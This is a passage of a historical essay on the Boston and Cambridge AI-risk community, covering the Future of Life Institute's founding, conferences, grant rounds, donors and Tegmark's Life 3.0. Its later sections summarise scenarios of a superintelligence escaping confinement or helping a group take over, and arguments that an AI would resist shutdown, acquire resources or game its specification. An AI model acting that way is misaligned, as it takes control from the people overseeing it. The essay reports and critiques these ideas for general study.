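# The AI-risk community in Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, 2014 to 2021

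## How the Future of Life Institute began in 2014

Between 2014 and 2021, a small circle of people in Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked on the danger that advanced artificial intelligence might pose to humanity. Its best-known part was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and four others founded in 2014. The rest were effective altruism groups at Harvard, at MIT and in the city, and local meetups for readers of the website LessWrong. These groups shared members, and FLI drew its first volunteers from them.

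The founders wanted to reduce existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The institute's main concern was AI, but it also took an interest in the existential risks from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

### The ideas and the older organisations

The worry about AI centres on superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. Those who worried about it in 2014 mostly did not picture a hostile machine. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* for the Chronicle of Higher Education, retold the standard illustration from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone gives a machine the goal of getting as many paper clips as possible. The machine works out that it could get more if it were smarter, so it repeatedly improves its own algorithm until it is powerful enough to turn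 the whole Earth into a paper-clip factory. Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, made the same point by noting that people who flood an anthill by building a hydroelectric dam do not hate the ants.

The paper-clip story illustrates two technical terms. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, which the paper-clip maker failed to do. Alignment is part of AI safety, the wider research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from future systems much more capable than today's. The wider term is needed because an obedient system can also do damage. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists the use of AI as a weapon or a tool of social control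 alongside the danger of an AI with the wrong values.

Most of the early audience for these ideas came from two movements. The rationalist community gathered around LessWrong, a website founded in 2009, to improve their reasoning, and many members came to worry about AI. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most. Much of their money went to global poverty charities, but some concluded that preventing extinction would help more people than anything else.

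Three organisations already worked on AI risk in early 2014. The oldest was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which began in 2000 under another name and had narrowed its work to technical research in 2013. Bostrom had directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since its founding in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge in England, was founded in 2012 by the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype. The field was small and had few donors. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel as the key funders of its early years, and describes the field at that time as closely tied to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology.

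### Five founders

Three of the five founders lived near Boston. Tegmark taught at MIT. According to the 2017 version of the Wikipedia article *Future of Life Institute*, his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, was a graduate student at Boston University, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was a graduate student at Harvard. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, worked at the University of California, Santa Cruz, though he had earned his doctorate at Harvard. Tallinn, the fifth founder, came to Boston as a visitor.

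The founders met first through physics and later through the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. Aguirre had co-founded the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds research on fundamental physics, and he, Tegmark and Tallinn had worked together on its 2011 conference. CFAR (2017) reports that Tallinn, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark attended its March 2013 workshop already wanting to do more about existential risk. That autumn they got to know the Boston rationalists. Krakovna met Tallinn and Tegmark when they visited Citadel, the shared house in Somerville where she lived. She had moved to Boston for her doctorate in 2011 and had not thought much about AI safety before then. Conversations with the local rationalists led her to take the risk more seriously.

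According to CFAR, meeting these people led the founders to build the kind of organisation in which idealistic volunteers supplied many of the ideas and did much of the work. CFAR quotes Tegmark as saying that "CFAR was instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute". CFAR wrote the account to demonstrate its own influence, so its claims deserve some caution. Krakovna was more measured in the same document, guessing that without the rationalists the institute would probably not have taken the form it did, but that some of the founders would most likely have started some project against existential risk anyway. That seems right, since Tallinn had already co-founded one such body and three of the five founders knew each other through physics.

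Krakovna said that Tegmark had pushed hardest to start the institute, correcting a LessWrong reader who supposed it was her. Tegmark had finished his book *Our Mathematical Universe* at the beginning of 2014, and she joked that he did not want to give the extra time back to his graduate students. On the book tour, he and Chita-Tegmark had visited MIRI, where he asked how he could help with existential risk. The person he asked later remembered only that the answer had been much more modest than a new organisation at MIT with a board of famous scientists.

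### March or May

Sources give different months for the founding of the Future of Life Institute. CFAR and the 2017 Wikipedia article give March 2014. The institute's *Our history* page puts both the founding and the launch event in May, and Krakovna also mentioned May when she announced the institute on LessWrong.

The institute existed before its launch on 24 May. Wei's blog post of 22 April, *We should take Skynet seriously*, quoted a newspaper article that mentioned it by name. The institute's *About us* page links the founding to a first informal gathering of board members and volunteers. The March date probably refers to that gathering and the May date to the public opening, though this is an inference, and the institute's own chronology does not separate the two.

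### Volunteers, money and advisers

At first the institute had no paid staff. Its main activity was holding brainstorming meetings, where local scientists, other researchers and rationalists discussed current and possible projects. Smaller groups then met separately to work on particular projects. Early plans ranged from improving Wikipedia's coverage of existential risk to bringing AI researchers together to draw up safety guidelines. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers and invited LessWrong readers to send suggestions for an "idea bank", but warned that the institute could act on only a fraction of them. The seed money came from Tallinn and from Matt Wage, a young finance trader and effective altruist who gave away a large part of his pay.

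The volunteers came from the Boston rationalists, the universities and the effective altruism groups, according to CFAR, and Citadel served as their hub. Rationalists and effective altruists elsewhere helped remotely, for example with the design of the website. The Future of Life Institute's *Past Volunteers* page lists eleven people, but it is hard to establish how many came from each local group because the categories overlap. A Harvard student, for example, could also attend LessWrong meetups and belong to an effective altruism group. Some of the eleven brought professional experience. Jesse Galef was a useful recruit for an organisation that meant to reach the public because, according to the institute's *Jesse Galef* profile, he had spent four years as communications director of the Secular Student Alliance and had handled publicity for the Reason Rally of 2012.

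Tegmark assembled an unusual advisory board for a group of volunteers that was only a few months old. It included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the Harvard geneticist George Church, the MIT physicist and Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman. One LessWrong reader asked what Freeman was doing on a *scientific* advisory board. Krakovna answered that he was an experienced science communicator and could advise on outreach, and she told another reader that Tegmark already had connections with both actors. She insisted that the board was actively involved, because its local members came to meetings and some of the others worked on projects remotely.

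### The op-ed and the launch

The article that Wei quoted was the institute's first appearance before a large audience. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek published it on the Huffington Post in April 2014. The Independent, a British newspaper, ran nearly the same text under a headline that began with the name of Stephen Hawking, the most famous of the four. The article was prompted by *Transcendence*, a film about a superhuman AI with Johnny Depp and Morgan Freeman.

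The four authors began with near-term dangers, noting that armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets. Somewhat later, they wrote, AI might bring both great wealth and great economic upheaval. They argued that machines can in principle surpass people in the long run, because no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than those in a human brain. Such machines could then repeatedly improve their own design, as the mathematician Irving Good had pointed out in 1965. The authors wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They compared humanity to people who receive a message from a superior alien civilisation, due to arrive in a few decades, and reply that they will leave the lights on.

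The article's argument from physics shows that superhuman machines are possible, but not when anyone might build one or whether self-improvement would be explosive or slow. That is less than the article's tone suggests. Even among sympathetic readers on LessWrong, one thought the piece had too little argument to persuade anyone who was not already worried, and another replied that six paragraphs for a general audience could hardly offer more than the authority of the signatures. By that standard Russell's signature mattered most, because he was a leading AI researcher and the other three were physicists writing outside their field. A former Berkeley student who had met him was startled to see his name there.

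The authors also complained that little serious research on these questions took place outside a few nonprofit institutes, and listed CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. The biographical notes under the article in The Independent did not mention that Tegmark had just founded the last of these or that the other three authors sat on its advisory board. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were also advisers to CSER, as Moss (2014) pointed out in a notice for Cambridge's philosophy faculty.

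The institute opened formally on the evening of Saturday, 24 May 2014, with a panel discussion in an MIT auditorium called "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks". Alda moderated. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, lists the speakers with their subjects:

| Speaker | Position | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| George Church | Geneticist, Harvard Medical School | Synthetic biology |
| Ting Wu | Geneticist, Harvard Medical School | Personal genetics |
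| Andrew McAfee | MIT Center for Digital Business | Automation, wealth and inequality |
| Frank Wilczek | Physicist, MIT | Near-term AI and autonomous weapons |
| Jaan Tallinn | Founding engineer of Skype | Long-term AI and the "singularity" |

Only Tallinn had superintelligence as his subject. Two of the five talked about biology. A week later, CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reprinted the mission statement, which referred to "safeguarding life" and to new technologies in general but did not mention AI. This breadth was partly deliberate, since Krakovna said that a young organisation should avoid narrowing its scope too early. But some areas were less developed than others. When a LessWrong reader asked which organisation to support against the risks of artificial biology, Krakovna had a long list of candidates but no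 single one to recommend.

### Outreach or research

The first question on LessWrong about Krakovna's announcement was how the institute differed from the three older bodies, which she had called its sister organisations. She described a division of labour. MIRI did technical research in Berkeley and, in its mid-2014 strategic plan, explicitly left public outreach and strategic research to the others. The Future of Humanity Institute and CSER did more research than FLI would. The Boston group would concentrate on outreach, for which it had a strong volunteer base and good academic connections. Its location also let it involve Harvard and MIT researchers directly in its discussions and decisions.

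One commenter objected that, on this description, the institute would promote other organisations' conclusions without doing any research of its own. The commenter suggested that those conclusions were worth questioning and that four organisations with such close ties ought to be debating one another. Krakovna asked what they would be expected to disagree about. The commenter had no particular issue in mind, but thought it unlikely that intelligent people who looked at AI risk for themselves would all reach MIRI's conclusions, and asked whether the institute would work with those who disagreed with MIRI on something significant. The exchange ended there. Another reader thought MIRI's line of research was narrow and wanted the institute to pursue others in parallel. Krakovna replied that outreach came first for the moment, but that strategic questions which might complement MIRI's technical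 work were also of interest.

The commenter had a point, and the overlaps in personnel make it stronger. Tallinn had co-founded two of the four organisations and was a key funder of the field. Four of FLI's five founders had attended CFAR's workshops, as had most of MIRI's staff. People with so much shared background could easily mistake their agreement for evidence that they were right. In Krakovna's defence, outreach to AI researchers differs from outreach to newspaper readers because specialists can challenge the arguments. In 2014, few of them had been asked in any organised way what they thought of the case for worrying about superintelligence. The plan to bring them together was therefore the closest thing the institute had to a test of the ideas it was spreading, and its volunteers spent much of their first year preparing a conference to do so.

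## Conferences, open letters and research grants, 2015 to 2021

The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn paid for all of it. Within six months it had led to an open letter, a $10 million donation and a competition for research grants. FLI repeated much the same sequence two years later.

### A private meeting and a public letter

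Seventy-nine people took part in the Puerto Rico conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). They were AI researchers from universities and companies, and specialists in economics, law and ethics. Their task was to identify promising lines of research. The organisers kept journalists out. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) states that nobody could pass on a participant's remarks without permission. A LessWrong reader noted in *Slides online from The Future of AI* that FLI did not make the meeting public until it was over. The reader was also struck by the guest list, which included Tesla and SpaceX head Elon Musk and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind.

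Because the conference was private, researchers could speak freely about a subject that newspapers often illustrated with killer robots. The privacy also means that outsiders can read the slides but cannot tell what the specialists disagreed about, so the conference left little evidence of how persuasive they found the case for worrying about superintelligence.

The open letter called for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, so that they do what people want, and came with a longer document of research priorities. By 11 January more than 70 people had signed, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included Russell, the DeepMind founders, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI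 also signed. The total passed 8,600 by the end of the year.

The letter had to be mild to suit both Yudkowsky and the research leaders of Facebook and IBM. Tegmark later acknowledged this in the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), writing that the letter had referred only "in vague terms" to keeping AI beneficial. By signing, many leading researchers publicly endorsed safety research as worthwhile, which was valuable to a field with so few academics, but the signatures do not show how many of them feared superintelligence.

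### Musk's gift and the headlines

Musk promised his $10 million on 15 January. In Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), a copy of the announcement, he explained that leading AI researchers were saying AI safety was important and that he agreed with them. FLI's press release on the grants, reproduced in Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015), also says that the signatories' agreement moved him to give. That agreement cannot fully explain the gift. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015) mentions that Musk was already an adviser to the centre and had been at the Puerto Rico conference, and he had signed the letter himself. The letter gave him a good public reason for a gift he may well have been considering already.

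The gift brought the letter to a much wider audience, though often under joking headlines. Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, listed coverage in Wired, TechCrunch, Mashable and others, including The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*. The car website Jalopnik ran *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You*. The articles were more sober than their headlines. Jalopnik repeated the institute's description of the letter, and The Christian Science Monitor quoted Tallinn's comparison of advanced AI to a rocket, which needs steering as well as acceleration.

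Coverage again drew on science fiction when FLI announced the grants in July. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) described the research as a way to keep AI from becoming like Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The Oxford Martin School used similar language in its headline, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. FLI also contributed to this. In its press release, it noted that a new *Terminator* film was opening that week, then quoted Tegmark saying that the danger of the *Terminator* scenario is that it distracts from the real issues. The institute's first op-ed had used the film *Transcendence* in much the same way.

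### How the competition worked

The Future of Life Institute offered about $6 million of Musk's money in its first round of grants. The call for proposals, which appears in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, excluded research that only made AI more capable. It gave priority to research that would help keep AI beneficial even if AI came to far exceed its abilities at the time, including work on near-term problems that might be a first step toward that goal.

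The call named four areas for computer scientists. Verification means proving that a system satisfies its formal requirements. Validity means ensuring that a system that meets those requirements doesn't also do things nobody wanted. Bostrom's paper-clip machine is a failure of validity, since it does exactly what its maker specified. Security covers deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and control covers people's ability to direct the system once it is running. Lawyers, economists and ethicists could also apply, for example to study liability for autonomous systems or how a society with little employment could flourish.

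The selection had two stages. Applicants sent a summary of 300 to 500 words by 1 March, and a panel decided whom to invite to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence. The panel then met in late June to rank the proposals by expected benefit per dollar and adjust the budgets. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation held the research money in a donor-advised fund and made the payments on FLI's advice.

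Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, followed the competition closely and eventually joined as a second funder, contributing $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total. One of its scientific advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, sat on the review panel. He argued for advancing eleven proposals to the second stage. Ten of them advanced, and four of those won grants.

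Open Philanthropy's grant also helped FLI deal with a restriction on Musk's donation. Musk had capped his contribution at $6 million and required FLI to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project funded in the first year would use none of the money for years two and three, so FLI could hardly spend the whole sum without turning short projects away. Open Philanthropy paid for some of these projects, and its staff persuaded other applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

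Open Philanthropy was pleased with the result but found parts of the process difficult. FLI's estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality had led it to expect considerably more very strong ones than it found. It attributed this to FLI's being both a partner in judging the proposals and an organisation seeking money. FLI also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and several applicants considered withdrawing because such a small grant hardly justified the long application. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that these withdrawals partly explained why relatively few of the winning projects dealt with deep learning, the training of large neural networks. In hindsight that was a serious gap, because deep learning became the basis of the AI systems that safety researchers now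 worry about most.

### Who received the money

Nearly 300 teams applied, asking for a total of $105 million, and FLI chose 37, or about one in eight. FLI's documents give different totals for the awards. The press release of July 2015 announced about $7 million. The annual report gives $7.1 million, but the individual awards it lists add up to $6.7 million. FLI's later page on the programme gives $6.5 million. FLI does not explain the differences, but some awards may have been reduced before they were paid.

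The listed awards averaged about $181,000, or $60,000 a year for a three-year project. Without one large award, $1.5 million for a joint AI policy centre at Oxford and Cambridge, England, the average falls to about $145,000, or $48,000 a year. Open Philanthropy was surprised at how cheap many of the projects were, since it would have expected a single graduate student to cost more than $60,000 a year.

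Very little of this money went to the institute's home city. Only one of the 37 lead investigators, the Harvard computer scientist David Parkes, worked in the Boston area. He received $200,000, about 3% of the total. Parkes expected that many people and companies would own AI systems with competing interests. He planned to use mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested parties produce good results for everyone (Kumar, *AI Researcher David Parkes*, 2016). A count of lead investigators may miss local partners in other teams. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) mentions the work of Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, among the results of the grants, although no award is in his name. Even so, the small local share fits with how little AI safety research there was in the city at the time.

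A larger share went to organisations that the founders knew well. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the Oxford and Cambridge centre belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER. Tallinn had co-founded CSER. MIRI researchers won two awards, CFAR won one, and a summer programme run by CFAR won another. These five awards came to almost exactly $2 million, three-tenths of the total. Hardly anyone else was working on the subject in 2015, so it would have been odd to pass these groups over, even though the result looks like a circle funding its friends. Open Philanthropy, which attended the final meeting, thought the panel had judged by quality and had not unduly favoured either the existing safety organisations or mainstream academics. However, Open Philanthropy helped fund the programme and had an adviser on the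 panel.

The other winners were mostly university researchers. Russell received $342,727, the largest award for a single project, to study how a machine could learn human values. Owain Evans at Oxford worked on a problem with that idea. Existing methods inferred people's preferences from their actions by assuming that people act optimally, so a machine watching someone procrastinate would conclude that the person preferred to miss the deadline. Dietterich's team wanted AI systems to detect situations their designers had not foreseen, and then act cautiously or ask for help.

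### What the grants achieved

Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme after a year and a half and cited FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. The second figure includes every workshop in which a grant recipient merely took part. FLI's 2016 report says that the grants paid for 15 workshops.

In its review, Open Philanthropy considered four projects particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine more promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It would probably not have funded the six projects on policy and strategy. Eight awards had gone to people or organisations within effective altruism who, it thought, would quite likely have done something similar anyway. Open Philanthropy did expect good results from the awards to CFAR and its summer programme, and had since made grants to both. It withheld most of the names to avoid harming reputations, and stressed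 that it had not examined the projects in depth.

About eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. That is a respectable record for the lowest-ranked projects, though the researchers wrote the reports themselves.

The review's most important worry was that researchers would describe their proposals as AI safety and then do work they would have done anyway. Open Philanthropy had become more concerned about this. The publications in the Future of Life Institute's 2016 report show how hard this is to judge from outside. "Safely Interruptible Agents", by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, examines how an operator can interrupt a machine that learns from experience without the machine learning from the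 interruptions to change its behaviour. Hardly anyone outside AI safety would have chosen this problem. Another paper on the list is about the Fourier analysis of hash functions. FLI counted it because the method could give formal guarantees about how a system reasons under uncertainty. That is a fair reason, but the paper would also look normal on the publication list of someone who had never heard of AI safety.

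The review was also partly a self-assessment, because Daniel Dewey, who made many of its judgements, had helped FLI run the competition before Open Philanthropy hired him, and FLI's staff read the text before publication. Its criticisms are therefore more credible than its praise. Open Philanthropy's broadest claim for the programme was that the competition had made safety research more respectable and prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they could contribute. Open Philanthropy did not know how large that effect was, and thought its own contribution was probably small, since the competition would have gone ahead without its money.

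### From Asilomar to the second round of grants

The next large conference took place in January 2017 at Asilomar, California. It began with a two-day workshop for the grant recipients, and 146 people attended the main meeting, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Musk and Larry Page of Google. FLI wanted a set of principles that researchers, companies and the public could agree on. After months of consulting AI researchers, its staff drew up a list, which the participants debated and edited until 23 principles remained.

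Tegmark thought the Asilomar AI Principles had "real teeth" compared with the 2015 letter, because they explicitly mention superintelligence, existential risk and AI systems that improve themselves. More than 1,200 AI researchers had signed them by early 2018, which was better evidence than the first letter that researchers would endorse the Future of Life Institute's central concern. But the principles are not binding, and California's unanimous endorsement of them in August 2018 was a concurrent resolution, which expresses the legislature's opinion. The institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) wrongly describes the resolution as a new law.

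FLI also campaigned against nuclear and autonomous weapons. By its own account, it helped persuade the Cambridge city council to vote unanimously in 2016 to divest the city's pension fund, which totaled $1 billion, from companies that produce nuclear weapons. In November 2017 FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film made with Russell about a future in which cheap autonomous weapons are everywhere and nearly impossible to stop. Russell showed it at a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons, and within a few months it had around 60 million views. It reached more people than any other FLI project in those years. The film did not lead to the ban FLI wanted, and in February 2019 Tegmark wrote that the UN effort to limit such weapons had collapsed.

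The second round of research grants, in 2018, was smaller but had a more ambitious subject, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. Musk again supplied the money, bringing his contribution to the two rounds to about $8 million of the $10 million he had promised.

| | 2015 round | 2018 round |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Nearly 300 | 181 |
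| Awards | 37 | 10 |
| Share of applicants who won | About 12% | About 6% |
| Amount requested | $105 million | $47 million |
| Amount awarded | About $7 million | $2 million |
| Average award | About $181,000 | About $200,000 |
| Awards led from the Boston area | 1 (Harvard, $200,000) | 1 (MIT, $150,000) |

The MIT award went to the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum for a project on fair cooperation. The largest awards, $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe at Yale for research on how to govern AI and to Marcus Hutter in Australia for a mathematical study of how to control a very general AI. In January 2019 FLI returned to Puerto Rico for a conference on beneficial AGI. Preparing for it had been the institute's largest project of 2018, but FLI's chronology lists no letter or set of principles from the meeting.

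### A few large donors

FLI could work this way because a handful of people funded it. In 2017 it received 160 donations, but only four donors gave $100,000 or more. Relying on them kept fundraising costs at zero and let a small, mostly unpaid group run an international grant programme. It also allowed one donor's conditions to shape the research. Musk's rule about even spending made short projects hard to fund, and FLI had to issue three-year grants as a series of one-year grants because of how the money arrived. Some recipients told Open Philanthropy that this made planning and hiring harder.

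In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the institute far more than it had ever received before. Longterm Wiki values the gift at $665.8 million. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* gives a lower figure for the institute's entire revenue that year, $549.5 million, up from $482,479 in 2020. Buterin gave cryptocurrency, whose price can change sharply within days, so the two figures may reflect different dates of valuation. By either figure, the gift was at least fifty times the roughly $10.5 million that FLI had spent from 2015 to 2018. It paid for a $25 million grant programme on existential risks in general, which began in 2021.

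Musk helped found the AI company OpenAI at the end of 2015 and later sued it. In 2025, during that lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed FLI over its ties to him. FLI had never hidden those ties, and had thanked Musk by name in its annual reports for both rounds of grants. By 2025, though, far more of its money had come from Buterin.

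## Max Tegmark's Life 3.0, its critics and his turn to AI research

Tegmark gave the fullest account of the ideas behind the institute in *Life 3.0*, a book for general readers that came out in August 2017, seven months after the Asilomar conference. He dedicated it to the FLI team and retold in the epilogue how they got started. The book has chapters on jobs, weapons, consciousness and the distant future of the cosmos, but its central argument is about superintelligence.

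### Life, intelligence and matter

Tegmark defines life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. He leaves out cells and carbon so that the definition covers machines. In an extract from the first chapter, published by Scientific American as *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, he divides life into three stages according to how far an organism can redesign itself. He calls an organism's body its hardware, and uses "software" for all the knowledge and procedures it uses to process what it senses and decide what to do.

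Tegmark classes bacteria as Life 1.0 because evolution shaped both their hardware and their software. A bacterium that swims towards sugar never learned to do so. Humans are Life 2.0. They can't redesign their bodies much, but they can learn French or tennis, and a girl who learns she is allergic to peanuts changes her behaviour at once. Tegmark estimates that a person's synapses store about 100 terabytes and human DNA about one gigabyte, so most of what an adult knows cannot have come from the genes. Life 3.0 would design its hardware as well as its software. None exists yet, though Tegmark says people with pacemakers and artificial knees might count as Life 2.1.

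Two reviewers criticized this scheme. Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, an essay for New Left Review, traced it to today's computers, which separate hardware from software completely, whereas learning French physically alters the brain's synapses. This is a fair objection to the classification, but it barely weakens the argument about risk, which depends on what machines can do, not on how much they resemble brains. In Physics Today's *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, the physicist Brian Keating objected that a thermostat would qualify as life and a bacterium might not. This seems to be a misreading, because bacteria replicate and thermostats don't.

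In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, according to the reading notes on sive.rs. The definition does not require consciousness, and the goals need not be good.

Tegmark (2017) also argued, in *Substrate-Independence*, that intelligence does not require flesh. He compared computation to a sound wave. A physicist can work out how sound bends through a doorway without knowing what air is made of, because the equation contains only one property of the air, the speed of the wave. Computation likewise doesn't depend on a particular material. Alan Turing proved that very different machines can carry out the same computations, so any matter will do if someone can arrange it into logic gates or connected neurons. If intelligence is a kind of computation, a machine can have it. Like the argument from physics in the institute's first op-ed, this shows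 only that intelligent machines are possible.

### The Omega Team and the intelligence explosion

Tegmark (2017) opens the book with a short story about the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company. The team has built an AI called Prometheus and made it especially good at programming AI systems. They start it at nine on a Friday morning. By ten it has redesigned itself once, and by nightfall they are using its tenth version to earn money on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They double their investment every eight hours until they are making about a million dollars a day.

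The team's security specialist vetoes computer games, which would earn more, because a game needs full access to the player's computer and Prometheus might use that access to escape onto the internet. The team makes animated films instead, which are only video files. Within three months the film business brings in over $100 million a day. The money pays for shell companies that sell Prometheus's inventions, then for free news channels that win the public's trust before trying to persuade people. Voters elect candidates Prometheus has picked. An alliance of companies takes over schools, health care and eventually most government work, until a single power runs the planet.

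Prometheus never disobeys anyone in this story. The Omegas take over the world, and most people are pleased with the results. Tegmark ends the story by asking what the team plans to do next, and in a later chapter he considers how Prometheus might break out and take over for itself. The opening is therefore a better illustration of what a few people could do with an obedient superintelligence than of an AI with the wrong goals.

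The Omegas' strategy relies on Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which depends on machine design being an intellectual activity. According to the notes on sive.rs, Tegmark expected a fast explosion to make it easier for one party to take over the world, and a slow one to leave many competitors.

### Twelve outcomes

Tegmark then describes twelve worlds that might follow, which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarised for the institute. Humans live well beside machines in some and die out in others. In three, humanity never reaches superintelligence because a surveillance state bans the research, society gives up modern technology like the Amish, or people destroy themselves first by other means.

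The scenarios differ most clearly in who holds power. In "Benevolent Dictator", everyone knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. In "Enslaved God", the people who control a superintelligence keep it confined and use it to produce wealth and technology, so the outcome depends on what they want, as in the tale of the Omegas. In "Libertarian Utopia", nobody rules. Humans, superintelligences and human-machine hybrids live side by side, and property rights keep the peace.

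The third arrangement looks the least stable, because superintelligent owners would have no evident reason to keep respecting the property of much weaker neighbours. Tegmark does not choose among the twelve scenarios. In his Wall Street Journal review, *When Machines Run Amok*, Rose (2017) thought that Tegmark's refusal to defend or refute most of them made the exercise "seem divorced from reality". Rose recognised that Tegmark meant to challenge readers to decide what they want, and called that noble but a little naive.

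### The argument about risk

Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, an extract from the chapter on goals, wrote that the real risk of very general AI "isn't malice but competence". His argument has four premises:

1. A superintelligent AI would be better at achieving its goals than people are at achieving theirs, so in a conflict its goals would prevail.
2. Almost any goal would give the AI reasons to avoid being shut down and to acquire resources, which would lead to conflict unless its goals matched human ones.
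3. Nobody knows how to give an AI goals that match human ones and stay that way.
4. People may build such an AI before anyone finds out.

To support the first premise, Tegmark invites readers to play against a chess engine, which will beat them every time. But the engine wins only at chess, and the loser can still close the laptop. The premise requires that intelligence also bring power outside the game. The Omega story describes one way it might, through money, hired engineers and voters.

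The third premise covers three separate problems. The first is that an AI must learn what people want, which is more than what they say. A passenger who asks a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible may arrive covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. Researchers hoped that machines could infer goals from behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. One observation is never enough, because an AI that watches a firefighter carry a baby out of a burning house might conclude that the firefighter values the child's life, or that she was cold. They hoped that observing many people in many situations would rule out the wrong explanations.

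The AI must also adopt the goals it has learned, since it is possible to understand what a politician wants without wanting it too. At first an AI is too limited to understand human goals, and later it may be powerful enough to refuse a correction. Tegmark feared that a rapidly improving system might spend only days or hours between these two stages. One proposed remedy is "corrigibility", which means building the AI from the start so that it does not resist when people switch it off and change its goals.

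Finally, the AI must keep its goals as it becomes more intelligent. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that it would do so automatically, since an agent that changes its goals becomes less likely to achieve its current ones. Tegmark was not convinced, because a better understanding of the world can make a goal meaningless. An AI told to maximise the number of souls that reach heaven, for example, might discover that there are no souls. He also pointed out that people use birth control, although evolution shaped them to reproduce.

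Omohundro's argument and Tegmark's doubts are in some tension. If Omohundro is right, an AI will defend its goals, whether they are good or bad. If Tegmark's doubts are justified, even an AI given good goals may not keep them. Either possibility supports Tegmark's conclusion that the work should start early, but he cannot rely fully on both.

### Krakovna's version without an explosion

Krakovna had made a similar case two years earlier, as a doctoral student at Harvard. Sceptics often dismissed AI risk because an intelligence explosion sounded like science fiction. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) considered an explosion fairly likely, but wrote that she would expect general AI to threaten humanity's existence even if she knew an explosion was impossible.

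Krakovna's reasons overlap with the premises in Tegmark's book, and both use the example of a car on its way to the airport. She also cited a real experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers. This met the specification in a way nobody intended, and she expected such surprises to be much worse from a system that was more powerful and harder to understand.

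She focused more on the people building AI than Tegmark did in his extract. Companies and governments have reasons to build the most powerful systems they can as quickly as possible. Many researchers would be tempted to connect a system to the internet because keeping it offline is inconvenient. Universities and governments react slowly enough that an AI could outpace them even if it took months or years to reach or surpass the human level.

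This means the case for worry depends less on one dramatic event, though speed still matters. If progress took decades, people would have much longer to correct an AI that was clever enough to understand them but too weak to resist, and Krakovna's point about slow institutions would be somewhat weaker.

### Pinker's objection

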